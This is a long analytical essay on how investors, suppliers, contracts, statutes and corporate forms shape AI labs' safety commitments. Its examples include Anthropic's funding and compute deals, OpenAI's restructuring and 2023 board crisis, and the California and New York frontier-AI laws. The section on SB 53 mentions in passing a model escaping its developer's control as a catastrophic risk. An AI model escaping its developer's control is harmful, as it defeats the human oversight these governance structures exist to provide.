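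Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) argues that the decision will make it harder in practice for shareholders to challenge an agreement's basic validity. This could especially hurt shareholders of private companies, who may not learn of a side letter until the company goes public. The Moelis agreement, however, was available in the company's public filings. Delaware courts sometimes suspend the time limit for suing when claimants could not have discovered a wrong, so a secret letter might stay open to challenge for longer.

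### What a board may now sign away

Section 122(18) allows promises that could either help or hinder safety. Larkspur's board could promise its Series C investor not to pause training for more than thirty days without the investor's consent. It could also promise a foundation that owns a few shares not to release a model before outside testers have examined it. Neither promise would need a stockholder vote. The foundation would have to be a current or prospective stockholder and give something in return, though the board would set the minimum.

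Under the section, a company cannot use a contract to contradict its own charter or to do anything the law forbids a charter to do. A contract could not excuse Larkspur's directors from their duty of loyalty, for instance, because a charter can't. A safety commitment in the charter also ranks above any private promise to an investor, so if the charter requires outside testing before every release, no side letter can waive that requirement.

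Directors still owe their duties to the company. According to the legislature's explanation of the bill, these duties apply both when directors decide to sign such a contract and when they decide whether to perform or break it. Shareholders can no longer argue that pre-approval covenants are forbidden, but they can still argue that the directors signed them carelessly or to protect their own jobs. If independent directors negotiated the terms and got a fair price, a court will usually defer to them.

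Courts scrutinize an agreement more closely when the other party controls the company. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the legal definition of a controlling stockholder. *Contract Rights and Control* (2025) points out that the definition includes anyone with a right "by contract or otherwise" to choose a majority of the board. An investor without that right counts as a controller only if it has a majority of the votes, or at least a third of them and real power over management. Vetoes alone are not enough, so a cloud company with non-voting stock, many consent rights and a contract to supply most of a lab's computing would fall outside the definition, however much the lab depended on it.

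A board may also decide to break a promise and pay damages. That option is reassuring if the company has promised an investor never to pause training, since directors who think a model is dangerous can pause anyway and face the investor's claim later. It is less so if the company has promised to test, because damages are no substitute for testing, and the foundation, like the holder of Series S, would need a court order.

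### The limits on Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google both have contractual limits on how much of Anthropic they may own. Press reports put Amazon's limit at 12%. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the November 2026 listing, which is compatible with the reported limit because the two figures measure different things.

Amazon invested partly through convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the notes can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%. The limit therefore does not oblige Amazon to sell shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the notes can convert into 1.84 billion shares in total. Notes for 293 million shares converted at the listing, and notes for the other 1.55 billion rolled over. The remaining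 notes will convert at the end of a quarter if there is room under the limit. Otherwise, Anthropic will repay them in cash when they fall due.

The 12% limit is still puzzling because Amazon also held preferred stock, which became about 1.64 billion shares at the listing. Anthropic had 13.22 billion shares outstanding afterwards, and 12% of that is 1.59 billion. If the limit used that count, Amazon's preferred stock alone would have exceeded it and no notes could have converted.

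| What the percentage counts | Amazon's shares | All shares | Amazon's stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outstanding, before any notes convert | 1.64bn | 12.93bn | 12.7% |
| Outstanding after the listing | 1.94bn | 13.22bn | 14.6% |
| Outstanding, if all the notes had converted | 3.48bn | 14.77bn | 23.6% |
| Existing shares plus all that Anthropic's plans and contracts could add | 1.94bn | 18.14bn | 10.7% |

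The limit almost certainly uses a larger total that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those it owes to employees. If Amazon converted exactly as many notes as the limit allowed, that total was about 16.1 billion shares. This is plausible, since the widest count, excluding Amazon's own unconverted notes, is 16.6 billion. Drafters can write such a limit using the definition of "Derivative Securities" in NVCA's *Model IRA* (2025), its standard investors' rights agreement, which covers anything convertible into common stock, including options. A limit that counts these securities in the company's total but not in the investor's own holding lets the investor own more than the stated percentage of issued shares.

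The limit also leaves most of Amazon's financial interest unchanged. At the offering price, Amazon's unconverted notes were worth about $128 billion, and their value moves with the share price, just as the value of stock would. Converting them would not let Amazon vote on ordinary stockholder matters, because they convert into non-voting shares.

Anthropic's final prospectus states that Amazon "has elected not to waive" the limit, which implies that Amazon could have waived it. A limit that the investor can waive on its own does little to protect the lab's independence. It may instead protect Amazon, since a smaller stake makes it easier to argue to competition authorities and accountants that Amazon has no significant influence over Anthropic.

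Google's limit looks more like a restriction that Anthropic wanted. Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic* describes court filings from 2025 showing that Google could own no more than 15% of the lab and had no votes, board seats or board observers. Britain's competition authority had concluded in November 2024 that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. By the time of the listing the limit was 14.99%, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and Google's stake was 13.4%.

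Google agreed to buy $10 billion of stock alongside the public offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Google would get fewer shares if the purchase took it over a contractual threshold. The rest of its money would then go into a note. Both companies' limits can thus turn extra investment into debt, and a large creditor has its own kinds of leverage.

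Anthropic acknowledges the conflict of interest in its prospectus, which describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A percentage limit addresses only their role as investors. It would not prevent a cloud company from using its position as a supplier to object to a safety measure that cost it sales.

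The limits matter more when Amazon or Google sells its shares. The shares generally become voting shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so a large sale would give the buyers many new votes. As long as the founders' company has 50.1% of the general vote, those new votes would mainly dilute the other public shareholders.

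### What Google promised DeepMind's founders

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. In a 2015 interview, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy that the conditions of the sale required Google to set up an ethics board and barred anyone from using DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* that Google and DeepMind had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the acquisition. Under the agreement as he described it, if DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly human abilities across many kinds of task, the ethics board would control it and Google could not take it over alone. Google could use anything DeepMind built short of that point, so the agreement's effect would depend heavily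 on who decided when DeepMind had reached it. Neither company published the text.

Google did not name the members of the promised ethics board or publish any decision by the board. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, but Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. By her account, a group made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team.

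The military condition is just as hard to trace. In 2024 *TIME* reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The contracts and the dropping of the pledge might each have been consistent with the 2014 condition, depending on its wording and on whether the parties had since changed it. The employees who signed the letter could appeal to the condition but didn't have its text.

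Even with a copy, outsiders would have trouble enforcing the contract. Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue on it. Since 1999, English law has also let an outsider sue if the contract gives them that right or is meant to benefit them or a class of people it identifies that includes them. A general promise to develop AI safely would probably not qualify. If the contract was with DeepMind itself, Google controlled both parties once it owned the company. If it was with the founders, they could have sued, but the defendant would have been their employer, and they could have settled or dropped the claim without telling anyone.

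The DeepMind agreement was not very durable, whatever its wording. Google and its counterparties could change it without a vote or public notice. The founders had the most bargaining power just before the sale, and they used it to get a promise that afterwards depended on their willingness to enforce it against Google. An independent foundation with its own right to sue and no jobs or shares at stake would have been a stronger counterparty.

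## Conditional funding and computing contracts

An investor with no vote, board seat or veto can still influence a lab by promising money in stages. The contract sets a condition, and a lab that doesn't meet it loses the money. AI labs have raised very large sums this way, often from companies that also sell them computing.

### How paying in stages gives an investor power

Suppose Larkspur's Series C investor had paid $100 million of its $250 million at closing and promised the other $150 million if Larkspur released its next model by June 30. In early June, outside testers ask for three more months. Waiting would cost Larkspur $15 million in lost sales plus the $150 million investment, for a total of $165 million. The board still decides whether to wait, but the condition may well change its decision. The investor can waive the deadline, and may ask for a board seat or cheaper shares in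 return.

Withholding the next payment is the mildest penalty for missing a condition. Some contracts let investors demand their money back, or convert it into debt instead of the shares they had expected. Those terms are more dangerous for a lab because it has usually spent the money by then.

Staging lets investors decide at each new round whether to keep funding a company. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors returned to check on them more often in industries with few physical assets and a lot of research. A condition inside a single round, which Kaplan and Strömberg found in 15% of their contracts, instead commits the investor to pay if the company succeeds. A foundation could use the same device for safety by promising Larkspur a second payment only if an outside evaluator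 had tested the model first.

Leverage can also come from dependence, without a contractual condition. If Larkspur buys all its computing from one cloud company, that company can indicate that a long pause would make renewal harder. A written condition has a trigger and an amount, so the lab can calculate what a decision will cost, and a court can decide whether the lab met the condition. A supplier relying on dependence can choose what to ask for and when, and outsiders may never find out.

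In April 2026, the chip company Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic's use of new computing capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Broadcom was describing a business risk in a regulatory filing, and its statement doesn't establish that any contract made commercial success a requirement.

### OpenAI's restructuring deadlines

Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors could earn. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. In two funding rounds, investors made some of their funding conditional on OpenAI changing this structure.

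| | Round of October 2024 | Round led by SoftBank, March 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | $6.6bn | Up to $40bn |
| Valuation, including the new money | $157bn | $300bn |
| What OpenAI had to do | Become a conventional for-profit and remove the caps | Complete its restructuring |
| Deadline | Two years after the round | December 31, 2025 |
| If it missed the deadline | The money would become debt, or investors could ask for it back | The total could fall to $20bn |

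Press accounts differ on the penalty in the 2024 round. *The New York Times*, which had reviewed documents from the round, reported that the investment would convert into debt, while Reuters reported that investors could reclaim it. Either way, OpenAI would have owed money it had raised as an investment.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, split its OpenAI funding round into $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion in December, and planned to find other investors for a quarter of the total. If OpenAI had missed both deadlines, it could have lost $20 billion in new money and been required to repay $6.6 billion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion.

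OpenAI completed a recapitalisation on October 28, 2025, about nine weeks before SoftBank's deadline. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the directors. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion in December.

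The conditions did not start the restructuring. Reuters had reported OpenAI's plans a week before the 2024 round closed, and OpenAI argued publicly that December that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its managers wanted the change and may have welcomed the deadlines, which gave them an argument to use with the others whose agreement they needed. Microsoft had to exchange its old rights for shares, the nonprofit's board had to approve the restructuring, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged it in court.

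Investors did not dictate the result either. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI dropped that provision in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general, and later made formal commitments to them. SoftBank still paid in full, so either its condition had never required the nonprofit to give up control or SoftBank chose not to enforce that requirement.

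The conditions probably affected the timing most, along with whether the caps could survive. Talks with Microsoft took up much of 2025, and both companies could have held out for longer if $20 billion had not depended on the date. A director of the nonprofit who wanted to keep the caps would have had to give up that money and find $6.6 billion to repay. The board gave up most of its practical choice about the caps when it let the company accept the money, and had very little left by the time it formally approved the recapitalisation.

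### Money from Google, Amazon and AMD

Anthropic's filings describe similar promises from its suppliers, although none of those disclosed depends on changing how Anthropic is governed. Amazon has paid in instalments from the beginning, about $8 billion since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). The newer agreements include conditions related to Anthropic's growth.

Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that the additional money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months and on conditions in certain computing contracts with other companies. Google can defer funding if Anthropic misses a revenue target, though according to Anthropic's prospectus, the company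 has historically exceeded the targets. Rijo describes $30 billion as tied to revenue, but that figure appears to include the stock Google had already bought.

Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic receives and deploys AMD's chips. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found from the November filing that AMD's commitment also depends on pricing, financing and purchase terms.

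Google bought $10 billion of stock in Anthropic's listing, and AMD bought $2.5 billion. Zinner reports that both purchases reduced what the companies would owe later under these promises.

| Investor | Still conditional after the listing | What Anthropic must do to get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $10bn | Meet revenue targets and conditions in other computing contracts |
| Amazon | $15bn | Reach capacity milestones, one for each $5bn |
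| AMD | $2.5bn | Deploy more AMD chips than the first $2.5bn required |

Amazon's and AMD's conditions also give Anthropic a reason to install more of the computing that they sell.

### Broadcom's notes

Under Broadcom's larger arrangement, an Anthropic subsidiary will lease computing equipment from Broadcom and owe a fee every quarter. Anthropic can pay some of those fees by giving Broadcom a note, or promise to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion. Rijo reports that Anthropic can't draw this money as cash, so it can't spend it on anything else.

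The notes carry interest at 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Anthropic doesn't pay the interest as it goes along. It is added to the debt each quarter and then earns interest itself. After five years, a $1 billion note would have grown to

- $1bn × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ = $1.56 billion at the normal rate
- $1bn × (1 + 0.13/4)²⁰ = $1.90 billion at the higher rate

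Anthropic could cover about a third of its five-year, $125.2 billion commitment to lease chips by borrowing from Broadcom through notes that can convert into shares, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

According to its prospectus, some failures to pay or perform could make much of the lease due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to cover it. Anthropic could therefore lose access to the credit when it needed it most.

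Broadcom would also absorb losses if Anthropic defaulted, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. In October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to put $63 billion into a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom's support covers less than the full $63 billion. According to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the support is limited to an amount equal to the first-lien loans, which are repaid first.

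That exposure gives Broadcom reason to renegotiate with a struggling Anthropic before demanding everything at once, but also to oppose a slowdown long before any default. Anthropic relied on Broadcom's credit as well as its chips because it had no credit rating of its own while it was private, as Semafor pointed out when lenders were arranging an earlier $36 billion of loans. A company that needs a supplier's guarantee to borrow has to consider the supplier's view of its plans, whatever the contracts require.

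### What a voluntary slowdown might trigger

Anthropic could slow down by pausing training, delaying a release or withdrawing a product. None of these steps alone is known to trigger a provision in the funding agreements. Their effects would come through revenue, computing capacity and missed payments.

Google's condition is the easiest to work through because Anthropic has published its quarterly revenue, which was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The table shows how the twelve-month total would change if a slowdown had begun at the end of September and either stopped growth or halved quarterly revenue.

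| Twelve months ending | If revenue stays at $17.0bn a quarter | If revenue falls to $8.5bn a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2026 | $50.2bn | $41.7bn |
| March 2027 | $62.4bn | $45.5bn |
| June 2027 | $67.8bn | $42.4bn |
| September 2027 | $67.8bn | $33.9bn |

The total keeps rising for nine months after growth stops, because weak early quarters drop out of it. Even if revenue halved, the total would not fall far until the following summer. A delay of a few months might therefore not cause Anthropic to miss a target, unless the targets rise steeply. Pausing training might also take a while to affect sales, since customers would keep using existing models until a rival had a clearly better one.

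Anthropic might reach Amazon's and AMD's milestones late if it took delivery of chips more slowly. Pausing only training need not affect the milestones, because Anthropic could still use new chips to serve customers. A supplier's own delays might also cause Anthropic to miss a milestone.

The cloud contracts pose a different problem, because Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion under commitments that run until 2033. Its minimum for Amazon is $110.0 billion, and that commitment runs until 2036. According to Zinner, Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier fails to fix a serious breach, though it can cancel the parts of Microsoft's that cover undelivered capacity. Deciding that a model is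 too dangerous to train would therefore not allow Anthropic to end the agreements.

The contracts with SpaceX, which cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, are much easier to leave. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore save money during a slowdown, but it could also lose the computing capacity if SpaceX cancels.

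Anthropic has enough cash to survive a short slowdown. Mowshowitz put its holdings at $131 billion before the listing, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. The total is $248 billion, ignoring what it earned and spent in between. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027. If revenue halved to about $34 billion a year, Anthropic would be $37 billion short, before salaries and other costs. It could cover that gap with its cash even if it lost all $27.5 billion of the conditional money.

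A slowdown of several years would be much harder to pay for. Cape Fear Advisors counts about $895 billion in commitments of every kind, of which about $214 billion is conditional or cancellable. The remaining $682 billion or so is more than 40 times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic could no longer pay its rent, the terms of the Broadcom lease could make a far larger sum due immediately. The fixed bills therefore put more pressure on Anthropic than any investor's condition does, and that pressure grows with the length of the pause.

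An industry-wide slowdown, which Anthropic prefers to stopping alone, might not remove these bills either. Google's and Amazon's minimums have some exceptions and adjustments, but it isn't clear that they would cover a pause that several labs agreed to. A lab that expects to need such a pause could negotiate an exception when it signs. It would have to offer something in return, since the supplier may be borrowing against the promised payments.

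Outsiders can estimate these effects only roughly, because Anthropic blacked out parts of the contracts. According to Rijo, the omissions include the revenue targets tied to Google's money, the units of capacity tied to Amazon's, the price of each group of chips and several conversion prices. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either column in the table above would fall short of the revenue targets or, without the capacity units, how many chips Anthropic could turn away before it delayed Amazon's next $5 billion.

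Anthropic could omit these terms, including the targets, only by treating them as immaterial to investors. Given its cash, it is reasonable to treat $10 billion that way. But the targets would be more useful to someone estimating how much a pause would cost the lab than to most shareholders.

### What competition authorities found

Competition authorities have seen contracts that are not public. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* a year later.

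The staff found that the cloud companies had received large equity stakes, rights to a share of revenue, and some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The labs had promised to spend much of the invested money on their partners' computing. Some partners also received technical and business information about the labs that others could not get. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers and for rivals to obtain computing and skilled workers.

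The report does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. To protect confidential information, it describes many terms without naming the partnership they came from, so it shows that some cloud investors had control rights but often not which investors or which decisions those rights covered. It also predates Anthropic's 2026 agreements with Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom. It is still good evidence that a supplier can have much more influence than its shareholding suggests.

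Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal as a merger if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's policy, meaning its management and commercial strategy, even without outright control. The CMA considers shareholdings, board seats and other arrangements, including finance. Its guidance gives the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the borrower followed a particular policy. This would count whether the threat rested on a contract clause or on the borrower's dependence on the lender.

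| Partnership | Decision | Did the investor have material influence? | Why the CMA did not go further |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left open | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google had not gained enough influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | Microsoft had not moved from influence to control |

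The CMA found that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI's policy for years without a seat on the nonprofit's board. By the time the CMA made its decision in 2025, OpenAI depended less on Microsoft for computing, which counted against a finding that Microsoft controlled it.

Neither CMA decision settles Anthropic's position today. The CMA cleared Google more than a year before Google promised the $20 billion tied to revenue targets, and it never decided whether Amazon had material influence. Anthropic's sales have since grown and would probably now be large enough for the CMA to review a new deal. The CMA was also looking for harm to competition, so a supplier might have too little influence to concern it and still be able to make a safety measure expensive.

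### How OpenAI's chief executive returned in 2023

The CMA opened its Microsoft inquiry a few weeks after a crisis at OpenAI in which investors with no board seats appeared to get what they wanted. On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. OpenAI's documents had advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". By late Tuesday, Altman was set to return and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

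Investors put pressure on the board first. Over the weekend, several pushed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing. The venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Despite this pressure, and after talks with Altman, the directors rejected his return on Sunday night and hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive.

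Microsoft then announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group there. On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. The board reached a deal with Altman on Tuesday.

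This sequence suggests that the threat of losing the staff mattered more than anything investors could do directly. A board can ignore shareholders who have no votes, but OpenAI's board would have had little left to govern if nearly all the company's researchers had gone. But the investors had only a weekend to act, and the directors might have given in to them after another week. The two pressures also built up over the same few days, so the order of events can't fully separate their effects.

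Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more credible. Hundreds of people can't easily leave together for a company that doesn't exist yet, particularly if some need a visa or expect to lose valuable shares. Microsoft promised to match their pay. It also had the computing capacity they needed and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so they could have resumed their work quickly. Few other employers could have made the same offer. Microsoft didn't need a vote to have power over the board, because it supplied OpenAI's computing and licensed technology from it.

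Investors also influenced the employees indirectly. Many employees stood to make a great deal of money from the share sale Thrive was leading, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead at the planned price without Altman. Some may have signed out of loyalty, or because their colleagues had. The letter does not show how many would have stayed if their shares had been worth nothing.

Written conditions seem to have played little part. Reporters found at the time that Microsoft had transferred only a fraction of its latest $10 billion, much of it as computing credit. Microsoft might have been able to slow the rest, but no published term made the money depend on who ran OpenAI. The episode is therefore much better evidence about dependence than about conditional funding.

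The board's own conduct may also explain why so many employees signed. The directors gave employees hardly any reasons for the dismissal, and Shear reportedly told people he would leave if the board could not document its case. Helen Toner, one of the four, later gave a fuller account, saying that Altman had withheld information and misled the board for years. She also said that employees had heard only two options, Altman's return or the company's destruction. If the directors had presented their evidence on the first day and named a successor whom the staff respected, fewer people might have signed.

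The directors still won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, Adam D'Angelo stayed on from the old board, and Altman accepted an independent investigation. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the law firm WilmerHale finished the investigation. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

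WilmerHale also found that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the crisis did not test whether a board could stand by a dismissal prompted by a dangerous model. In such a case, employees who understood the danger might have supported the directors, but those who disagreed could still have accepted Microsoft's offer.

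## The legal forms of a safety commitment and how each can be undone

OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it was of little use once the staff threatened to leave. Most tests of a safety commitment will be quieter, with someone at the lab proposing to drop a promise that has become expensive to keep. How easily the lab can drop it depends largely on the promise's legal form. Besides the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board, the main forms AI labs have used are published safety frameworks, public benefit corporations, control by a nonprofit, and shares that give the founders a majority of the votes.

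### Published safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a lab describes the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Unless a statute requires the framework, it is ordinary company policy, which the lab can change without a stockholder vote.

The main labs have different rules for amending their safety frameworks. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic also committed to publishing each new version before it took effect. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and management decides whether to adopt them, though the directors can overrule management. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as of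 September 2025, had no special procedure for amendments, which left them to management. None of these rules is harder to change than the framework that contains it, so a board that can approve a weaker framework can also approve an easier way of amending it.

A good reason to keep frameworks easy to change is that the people who write them have to guess what the next model will be able to do, and will sometimes test for the wrong thing. If a lab needed a stockholder vote to correct a mistake, it would correct it late. But the same freedom lets a lab relax a safeguard just when that safeguard is about to delay a valuable product.

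### What California and New York add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made frameworks mandatory for the largest developers. The requirement applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Examples include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

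New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law, the RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies much of California's wording but goes further in several places.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
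| Developer must follow its own framework | Yes | Yes |
| After a material change to the framework | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Who can sue over a breach | The attorney general | The attorney general |

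Neither law sets a minimum level of safety. A lab decides what its framework promises, and the state can then penalise it for breaking the promise. The lab may also weaken the framework, provided it publishes the new version and gives a reason. DLA Piper (2025) points out that California's act doesn't define "material modification", so the lab is the first to judge whether a change is large enough to announce.

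The 30 days start when the framework changes, so on a lenient reading, a lab could relax its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new text four weeks later. This would be somewhat hard to hide, because with each new model the lab must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework. A court might also hold the lab to the published version until it published a new one.

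Labs can also choose which of their promises carry a penalty if broken. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and a European code of practice, and kept its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, found the newer document weaker. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of ability in biology, hacking or AI research. The newer framework has no such rule and applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, while the older one also covers models used only inside the company.

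OpenAI risks a penalty if it breaks the newer framework. The risk is less certain if it breaks only the older one. California's attorney general could argue that the older document also meets the act's broad definition of a framework, or that OpenAI made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which the act separately forbids. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would give OpenAI a defence.

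The penalties are small compared with a large lab's revenue. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue of about $128,000 a minute, Anthropic takes in the maximum Californian fine for one violation in roughly eight minutes. One decision might count as several violations, and a suit by the state could hurt a lab's reputation more than the fine would. Still, the fines alone would not make a lab keep to its framework if it expected to lose months of sales by doing so.

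Members of the public can't sue under California's law, so when critics claimed that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke it, they could only publish the claim and hope that the attorney general would act. The law helps the attorney general find out about violations. Labs may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks for reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach, and those employees can sue if they are punished. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter.

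Investors cannot waive a statutory duty, which gives it an advantage over any contract or charter clause. A new investor could demand a weaker framework, but could not demand that the lab keep the change secret or ignore the framework it had published. Undoing the duty itself would take a legislature, Congress or a court. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a lab could escape part of the duty through such a contract.

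New York's law will also produce some information about control, because every large developer must file an ownership statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office has broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or has done so in the past five years. A listed company must list only owners of 50% or more. OpenAI would have to name Microsoft, while Anthropic would not have to name Amazon or Google. Whether Anthropic would have to name the founders' company, which has votes but no claim to profits, depends on how the office interprets an "interest" in the developer.

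### The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation

Frameworks govern particular tests and releases, while public benefit corporation status changes what directors may consider in every decision. *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, by Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, dates Delaware's version to August 2013. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance profit, the stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects, but the law does not specify how much weight each must get.

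The statute also protects directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved their decision. Owning stock in the company is not alone a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. This matters because a Delaware charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith or disloyalty. A stockholder who wins a suit might therefore get a court order but no money from the directors.

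Stockholders can sue to enforce the public benefit duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. At Anthropic's public offering price, 2% of the company was worth about $22 billion. Now that it has listed, holders of about 24,000 shares can sue. Going public exposes a lab to investors who want quick profits, but it also makes the ownership threshold for enforcing the public benefit duty far easier to meet. OpenAI has not listed, so its plaintiffs need the full 2%. That was some $10 billion of stock at the October 2025 price, when OpenAI's nonprofit received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion.

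Only stockholders can sue, and their financial interests are among those the directors must balance. Under the statute's express terms, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. An investor could use the same right to sue to argue that a board had given too much weight to safety and too little to profit. The protection for directors would probably defeat that claim as well as a claim that the board had been careless about safety.

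Defenders of the public benefit corporation think this protection is its purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth, so in Gadinis's view refusing would have broken the directors' duty to stockholders, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on the public and turned him down.

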